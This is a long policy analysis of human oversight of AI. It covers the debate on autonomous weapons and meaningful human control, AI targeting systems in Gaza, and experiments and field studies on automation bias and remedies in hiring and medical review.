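Supporters and opponents of a new treaty agree that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Anyone who uses these weapons must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Opponents conclude that the law needs better implementation but no new rules. Britain took this view in 2013, when a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that existing law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons". The United States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the key issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It wants states to ensure that they do through practical steps in design, development and deployment.

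There are also military reasons to resist requiring human control during an attack. The War on the Rocks article notes that American forces are preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A drone that has to wait for approval would be of little use there. A machine may also be better than a tired soldier at telling a launcher from a lorry, and if so, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths.

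The International Committee of the Red Cross argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons because the user of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, and so may struggle to judge the likely harm to civilians. It wants the treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest (statement quoted by Anews). Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that autonomous weapons could weaken accountability for unlawful killings, and wanted states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. Sparrow goes further, arguing that someone must be answerable for each death, which would rule out the weapons altogether.

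The argument from unpredictability is strong because existing law sets out what the commander with the drones must weigh, but not how much she must know about a target or how many hours beforehand she may decide. A treaty could set such limits. It might also put pressure on states that do not join, since Article 36 expected a ban to stigmatise the weapons.

DiNapoli argues that if machines could not comply with the law, using them would already be illegal, which is a difficulty for people who want new rules on that ground. Supporters of a treaty can reply that states disagree about what compliance requires, as the British doctrine note showed. DiNapoli's own reason for keeping humans involved is that they can recognise the humanity of the people on the other side. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that follows enemy fighters through a city, waits until they turn into a quieter street, then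 kills them and several bystanders. One block further on, there would have been no bystanders. DiNapoli considers the strike lawful but thinks a human might have waited longer. The example is weaker than it looks, because a lawyer could argue that waiting longer was a feasible precaution required by law, and a programmer could instruct the aircraft to do so.

### Control over the whole process

DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to replace terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" with "meaningful human control" as its standard for AI in targeting. The department's directive does not use the loop terms, but Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to weapons that an operator supervises. A person "in the loop" may do very little. For example, the operator of the Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds,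 has only a moment to press the button that authorises firing.

DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test a system, when they operate it, and when they supervise it. He argues that less involvement at one of these stages requires more at another. He compares this to a father who trusts his own child to stop at the road, because he has taught her to for years, but who may have to take a neighbour's child by the hand. Similarly, thorough testing may justify letting C-RAM fire by itself.

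This is looser than most earlier definitions, which DiNapoli collects from four organisations:

| Organisation | What the human must know | What the human must do | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Full awareness of the target area | Take an active part, with time to deliberate | Rapid suspension or abort |
| Center for a New American Security | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Make informed, conscious decisions | Not required |
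| Article 36 | Accurate information on the aim, technology and context | Exercise timely judgement and action | Potential for timely intervention |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Enough about the weapon and its surroundings | Supervise, within limits on targets, place and time | Required |

DiNapoli rejects a general requirement that humans be able to intervene because many states already use defensive weapons that would not meet it. The Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for a lack of control when the weapon selects a target. That doubt seems justified for the drones, since no test can establish who will be on a particular road at a particular time. It applies less to C-RAM, whose targets are incoming projectiles.

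The three stages help to determine who should answer for a mistake. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to kill a man of 30 to 40 in a blue hat within a small area, and it kills a civilian. If several men there fitted the description, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be responsible. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible. DiNapoli says that meaningful control "ensures accountability", but admits that investigators would need good records to tell these cases apart.

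### Software that suggests targets

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets to people. DiNapoli considers this a serious gap because armed forces already use such software. Israel's military has said its system, the Gospel, produces recommendations for an analyst, with the goal of "a full match" between the machine's recommendation and the human's identification. A full match is by itself little evidence of how well analysts review the recommendations, since they could reach it by investigating every target or by approving everything.

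In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published claims by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that another system, Lavender, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the army's rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

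The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does. They conflict less about the review, because the army could require an independent examination even if officers had no time for one. Without the army's records, outsiders cannot tell how typical the 20 seconds were. If the officer's account is accurate, he had the authority to refuse a target but knew too little to judge when he should. Checking that a target was male could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

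## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Outsiders cannot tell from the Israeli officer's account of 20 seconds per target how many wrong targets he approved, because they do not know which targets were wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving reviewers cases with known answers, or advice in which they have planted a bias. They then count the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they miss and the correct answers they change to wrong ones.

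### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, which the EU AI Act expects overseers to be aware of, leads people to make two kinds of error. They make what are usually called errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026, a paper on software security).

Suppose the hiring tool gives a score of 41 to an applicant whose CV lists exactly the right course. A recruiter who reads the CV but follows the score and rejects him makes an error of commission. Suppose the tool also flags CVs with suspicious dates, but misses one with an invented degree. If the recruiter lets that CV through when she would have phoned the university had she been working without the tool, she makes an error of omission.

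People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion or disuse. A recruiter who has seen many false alarms may ignore a correct flag. A fair test has to count this error too, because a test that counted only the bad advice people followed would find no fault with someone who ignored the tool completely.

Bias is also hard to distinguish from ordinary human error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a measure that a 2012 review proposed. Participants judge a case alone and then see the system's output. Researchers count how often participants abandon a correct judgement in favour of a wrong output, which excludes mistakes they would have made anyway. In a similar test with a language model, physicians resisted its wrong advice about 65% of the time when their own answer had been right (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead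 to false reliance* (2026)).

A reviewer who makes a few errors of commission, following the system when it is wrong, is not necessarily irrational. If the system is right more often than she is, deferring to it may be her best policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The main hiring experiments support this, because their participants treated AI advice very differently.

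### Screening CVs with racially biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found that people followed biased recommendations very closely. They analysed choices by 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

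The first round had no AI. In later rounds participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderate bias either matched or reversed preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models.

For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, participants without AI chose mostly White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take both members of one group, so the 90% means that participants took both White candidates the AI had recommended about nine times in ten. When the AI was moderately biased, the figures were 75% and 25%, about the same as the AI's own rates.

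Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor shifted their choices for high-status jobs about 45 percentage points towards non-White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Participants who took a test of their unconscious racial associations before screening chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

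The four candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so a participant with no reason to prefer one could sensibly use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. This is close to what Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination. Participants did not have to ignore evidence that a particular candidate was better, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. They did fail to resist a racial pattern in the recommendations, though each of them saw only three rounds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that review does not filter out this kind of bias, but weak evidence about whether people would reject an obviously better candidate because a tool told them to.

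The participants were not recruiters either, although Norton (2026) calls them that in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Many had hired or managed people, and in an exploratory analysis this experience made no clear difference to their choices, but people who screen CVs for a living might choose differently.

### Professionals who were slow to follow the AI

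For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew. Members of the public spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a proxy for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back, as a proxy for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models did not use either characteristic.

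Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

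The warning made no apparent difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either AI. But they seldom followed either. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it turned into a preference for men, and participants also discriminated against Italians. So even reviewers who often rejected the advice passed on some of its bias.

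Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Participants' stated preferences predicted their choices, but about equally strongly whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The AI seems to have neither removed nor strengthened the prejudices people brought to the task.

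These findings cast doubt on the EU AI Act's heavy reliance on telling reviewers about a system's limitations, because the reviewers knew that the system might discriminate and it still influenced them. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own researchers draw a similar lesson and call for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias. They also recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

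The online participants often copied the AI, while the professionals largely ignored it. The professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any advice, and their applicants differed in ways they could judge. The online participants had nearly equal candidates and a four-minute limit. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither experiment was designed to separate their effects.

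### When the quality of the AI varies

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate AI tool leads to better decisions. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, and asked them to judge candidates for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the job applications from an OECD survey that included maths tests, so he could check every decision against a test result.

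Each recruiter assessed 44 applications, starting with 12 for practice, with feedback after each decision. The other 32 counted and came without feedback. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI tool that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and those with a tool knew how accurate it was. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 people who failed an attention check, which left about 40 in each group.

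| Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | about 75.5% | about 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | about 74.5% | about 19 seconds |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | about 85% | about 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool spent longer on each application and did slightly better than those with the 85% accurate tool. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a reviewer weighs the effort of checking a case against the chance that the AI is wrong. The more accurate the AI, the fewer cases seem worth checking, and errors in the unchecked cases go through. He concludes that firms may sometimes want a less accurate AI to keep people alert.

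The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but still borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The evidence for a difference in time was much stronger.

Recruiters with the 85% tool in one sense trusted it too little, although the title suggests they trusted it too much. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, and overriding the tool lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool rejected 15% of its recommendations, even though they had been told it was more than 99% accurate. Experienced recruiters gained less from that tool than inexperienced ones did. The paper's model leaves out wrong overrides because, in it, a person who makes the effort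 always finds the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### The record up to 2023

A larger set of older experiments shows the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

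On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23). They therefore did not achieve synergy, the most demanding of the three aims that Gaube and colleagues set out for oversight.

The averages hide a sharp divide. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same kind of participants and an AI of the same accuracy:

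| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their hypothesis is that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI, which fits the recruiters who rejected nearly perfect advice. This is a concern for anyone who relies on human review, because AI systems have improved greatly since 2023 and will more often be better at the task than their reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average.

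### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose a hiring tool makes 1,000 decisions to invite or reject applicants, and 5% of them are wrong. A recruiter checks every decision, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions. She fixes 15 errors but introduces 38, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 73.

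The tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. The reviewer corrects 15 of those errors, which leaves 35, but she also overrides 38 of the 950 correct decisions. That is only 4% of the correct decisions, but it raises the total number of errors from 50 to 73.

The general rule needs three quantities. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. After review, the error rate is:

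e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the share of cases where she removes an error, and the right side is the share where she adds one. In the example, 0.05 × 0.30 is 0.015 and 0.95 × 0.04 is 0.038, so her review adds more errors than it removes. For review to reduce errors, more than half of her overrides must be right, but only 15 of her 53 were. Her employer couldn't learn this from her override rate of 5.3% alone.

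The next table keeps the same recruiter and changes only the accuracy of the tool.

| AI error rate | AI errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 32 | 172 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 36 | 106 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 40 | 47 |

The reviewer helps only if the tool is wrong more than about 12% of the time. As the tool improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly override. If the tool were wrong 1% of the time, she could override only about 3 in every 1,000 correct decisions before doing more harm than good.

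In practice, d and f would vary. A recruiter who trusts a better tool may check less, as recruiters did in Dell'Acqua's experiment, and so catch a smaller share of its errors. She may also override it less often, which would leave more of its correct recommendations in place. Dell'Acqua's averages imply that recruiters using the 85% tool caught about half of its errors but overrode about a fifth of its correct recommendations, raising errors from 150 to about 255 per 1,000. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation for the 75% tool gives an implausible catch rate of about 95%.

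One objection that matters for policy is that the calculation counts every error equally, although wrongly rejecting a good applicant may be much worse than interviewing a weak one. If all 15 errors that the recruiter corrected were wrongful rejections, and all 38 that she introduced were wasted interviews, her work would be worthwhile as long as a wrongful rejection were more than about two and a half times as bad as a wasted interview. Many applicants would say the difference is far greater than that.

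The employer also does not have to send her every case. Suppose the tool can identify 100 doubtful cases, which contain 30 of its 50 errors. If she reviews only those, she catches nine errors and adds about three, so the total falls from 50 to about 44. But she never sees the other 20 errors. These are the high-confidence mistakes that Google warned about in its 2019 white paper, and the affected applicants would have to appeal to get them corrected.

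### What a short experiment leaves out

These experiments can show that changing the AI changed people's decisions, but not how often reviewers catch errors at work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could win $20 and the European professionals earned a few euros, but no one in either experiment could lose a job or face a discrimination claim over a bad decision. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, or might make them rely more on the tool's recommendation because following it is easier to defend afterwards.

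The tasks were also short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. A recruiter who has used a tool for two years may know its weak points better than anyone could after an hour, or may have stopped looking for them.

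Berger and colleagues argue that the record is therefore too pessimistic. Human-AI teams tended to do slightly better than the stronger partner alone when participants got feedback, and slightly worse when they got none. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). This evidence is tentative because no experiment in the set varied only feedback. Even if feedback helps, that may matter little in hiring, where such feedback is rare. Some of the European professionals complained in interviews that without feedback they could not judge their own decisions or the AI's.

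Participants in the three hiring experiments also made their decisions alone, with no colleague to ask about an odd score and no manager to question their repeated disagreement with an expensive tool. The European interviews, with 13 volunteers, suggest that such pressures matter. The professionals saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If a company's guidelines favour accepting the score, a recruiter who spots an error in an experiment may let the same error pass at work.

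## Experiments on ways to improve human review

In the hiring experiments, reviewers let some of an AI tool's bias through and also overrode some of its good advice. Other researchers have tried to improve review by changing when reviewers see the AI's answer, what else they see, what they are told beforehand, or whether anyone tests them. A good remedy has to make reviewers reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more correct ones, because when a tool is accurate, wrong overrides can easily outnumber corrections.

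### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A recruiter who sees a score of 41 before she opens a CV may read the CV looking for reasons for that score. If she has to record her own decision before seeing the score, it cannot influence her reading, and she will notice any disagreement with the tool. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

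In *To Trust or to Think*, an early test on AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead develop rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. In their experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing designs, which are meant to make people think about the AI's advice, reduced overreliance (accepting the advice when it is wrong) more than explanations alone did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The most effective designs also tended to frustrate users, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

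Later results were less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, and an employer cannot assume that all its recruiters enjoy such thinking.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

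In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging first helps when an AI system gets steadily worse. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half were abnormal, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that they were right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

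Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave their own classification, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but less accurate than the judge-first group's initial answers, which stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last block, the judge-first group's final answers were 52% correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Some judge-first participants had therefore replaced a correct initial answer with a wrong one.

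Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

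This is a good reason not to rely on judging first as a safeguard, but only weak evidence that it does harm. The groups did not differ overall, and the gap in the last block was little more than one recording in ten. The mismatched images may have caused some of that gap. Real systems rarely fail so quickly or so completely. But a slower failure might be even harder to notice, and doctors at work are often tired or short of time.

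If reviewers judge first, the tool also no longer saves them any reading time. Schlicker and colleagues point out that independent assessment may help people keep their skills, which could justify using it on a sample of cases.

### Giving help without giving the answer

A tool can also leave part of the work to the reviewer. For example, it could list the requirements of a job and show where to look in the CV, instead of scoring the applicant. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, direct answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse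 at detecting even obvious errors.

Spatola's article gives no figures, but the result raises a problem for anyone testing a review process. Recruiters might catch errors in the first week because they do not yet trust the tool, then miss the same errors six months later. He therefore recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated use.

Two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. *AI Watchdog* describes the evidence on partial solutions as mixed, because they worked better than no explanation but less well than the complete solution.

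### Explanations and confidence

Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations did not seem to reduce overreliance on AI tools and might even increase it, although explanations should let a reviewer check a tool's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In their five studies with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. An explanation may therefore fail because it does not make checking easier. If the hiring tool shows "15 points off for a gap from March 2021 to May 2022", the recruiter can check one line of the CV, but if it shows "weak overall fit", she has to read the whole CV, just as she would without the explanation.

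More recent evidence supports this only in part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant average benefit from explanations or confidence levels.

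A tool can instead give reasons why its output might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which these counter-explanations led to less overreliance than ordinary explanations. They could also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs, so the paper proposes showing them only when the user's trust is high.

Reviewers should be able to use confidence levels to decide which cases to check, but only if the levels stay accurate. The physicians saw one overall accuracy figure, not a confidence level for each recording, and that figure was badly out of date by the second block. A hospital or employer that publishes such a figure needs to keep measuring it.

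### Warning reviewers about errors

A warning is easy to add and should make reviewers look for mistakes. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to play HR professionals and use an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the researchers planted three errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find the errors only by clicking through from the overview to individual applicants.

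One group received basic instructions. A second group was also told that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with eight in the basic group, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. In the second task, the warned group spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for the basic group.

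This extra checking did not clearly improve their choices. Out of five suitable applicants, the warned group found an average of 4.39 in each task, while the basic group found 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The task was fairly easy, so there was little room to improve. In the second task, the warned group also spent its extra time on conversations that did not reveal the planted errors. But its members rated their own decisions at 4.26 out of five, compared with 3.72 in the basic group. An employer that only asked its recruiters whether a warning had helped could easily get the wrong answer.

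Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked more tended to choose better applicants. Checking may have improved their choices, or careful people may both check more and choose better. More specific warnings may not solve the problem either, since telling the European hiring and lending professionals how their AI might discriminate made no apparent difference.

### Making reviewers justify their decisions

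The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether people check more when they expect to defend their decisions. A third group was told that the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible than the basic group, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants.

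Older research was more positive. In work by Skitka and colleagues from 2000, which the paper cites, people responsible for their overall performance checked automated recommendations more and made better decisions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a similar effect when people were paid for accuracy. Across its five experiments, people with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. They gave fewer correct answers than people without AI when they weren't paid for accuracy. Paying them for it made them rely on the AI less and override it more often.

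Overriding was a good policy in those experiments because the advice was usually wrong. The same readiness to override could do harm if the tool were accurate.

The results may differ because people were accountable for different things. Skitka's participants were accountable for their performance, and the 2026 experiments rewarded correct answers. Kupfer's participants only expected to give reasons, and a recruiter can justify a rejection by pointing to the score. No experiment here compares the two kinds of pressure. Employers would also struggle to reward accuracy in hiring because they seldom find out which decisions were right. If they ask recruiters for reasons instead, they should require them for accepting a score as well as for overriding it, to avoid the incentive to agree that Sterz and colleagues warned about.

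### Training on examples of failure

Reviewers can learn from past failures what errors look like and where to find them. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggest that reviewers want this knowledge. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used the AI's known weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

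There is some indirect evidence that experience with errors helps. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with a less accurate tool learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect. But they learned through practice, not through a course on known failures.

Medical research has not isolated the effect of training either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI support may help doctors more when they also receive AI-literacy training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares wrong AI advice with error-free advice, but all its participants had AI training, so it cannot show what the training contributed. General professional experience may not be a substitute for training, since it made no difference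 to the results of the heart-sound study.

### Mixing known errors into the work

An employer could add fictional applications with known scoring errors to those its reviewers check. Airports already use a similar method. Security screeners see very few real weapons, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, so most airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of some passengers' bags. The screener learns immediately whether she caught the fake weapon, and the airport gets a record of her performance.

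This would tell the employer how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both among experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. Overriding every rating they objected to would have reduced total errors only if nearly a fifth or more of the AI's ratings were wrong.

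The experts caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. An employer that plants only glaring mistakes will therefore think its recruiters are better at catching errors than they are. The experts also seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI was right (17% of cases) or wrong (21%). A test of reviewers should measure both whether they notice a problem and whether they change their decision.

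The EDPS checklist and Neely's commentary *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) both recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. Neely also recommends that companies set thresholds at which the system must hand the decision to a person. Planted errors can measure how well reviewers perform, but it is less certain that they improve performance. More frequent errors and quick feedback should keep reviewers alert, but might also make them too suspicious of correct outputs.

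Known cases can also be used to test the AI. A hospital that regularly ran recordings with confirmed diagnoses through its system could have detected the fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% without relying on doctors to notice it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than individual physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor patterns across many cases.

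These experiments measured different things, so the effects in the table are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Size of effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Schlicker and colleagues, 48 physicians and students | No overall gain; 52% correct in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first | An earlier benefit in single decisions, greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking |
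| Partial explanations | *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 and 210 people | Less reliance on wrong suggestions | Short tasks with clear answers |
| Explanations | Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people | Less overreliance in some conditions; no significant average benefit in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues | Checking the explanation is easier than doing the task |
| Confidence levels | Vaccaro and colleagues, 106 experiments | No significant average benefit | None established |
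| Warning about errors | Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people | More checking (d of about 0.6), but no better choices | Simulated hiring, mostly with students |
| Having to give reasons | Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people | No significant change in checking or choices | None established |
| Rewards for accuracy | *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, five experiments | Less reliance and more overrides | Advice that was usually wrong |
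| Training on failures | Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters (indirect) | Effect of training not isolated | Improvement with a weaker tool, mainly among experienced recruiters |
| Planted errors | *EduPanel*, experts rating teaching videos | Measured performance, not improvement: 44% caught, 10% false alarms | Larger errors were easier to catch |

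## Field studies of human review in working organisations

In a working organisation, the employer sets the workload and has often bought the AI tool to save time. The employer may never learn which outputs were wrong, so field studies measure errors less precisely than experiments do, but they show what people do when reviewing AI outputs is their job.

### Hiring managers in the UK

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked voluntarily to the ICO, the UK regulator, about their use of automated recruitment tools. The ICO reported on these talks in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026). The employers mostly used the tools early in the process, before anyone had spoken to the applicants. They used them for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate jobs, where CVs tend to look alike or show little experience.

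Most of these employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage themselves. But the ICO concluded that many of the employers were likely to be making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement.

The ICO disagreed with the employers mainly because of what happened to low scorers. A case study in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green and lets the manager read their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice she starts with the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although a person carried them out. The ICO reports often seeing evidence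 that managers were unlikely to look at lower scorers' answers.

One hiring round can therefore include a careful review for the person who gets the job and none for the person with 41 points, partly because there are so many applications. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. One recruiter would need more than 800 hours to read them all at five minutes each, and the company uses the tool to avoid that work.

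The report was not an audit, and employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others. The ICO does not say how many of the 30 had the problem, and it did not examine outcomes, so readers cannot tell how many good applicants lost a chance. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks. In that survey, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

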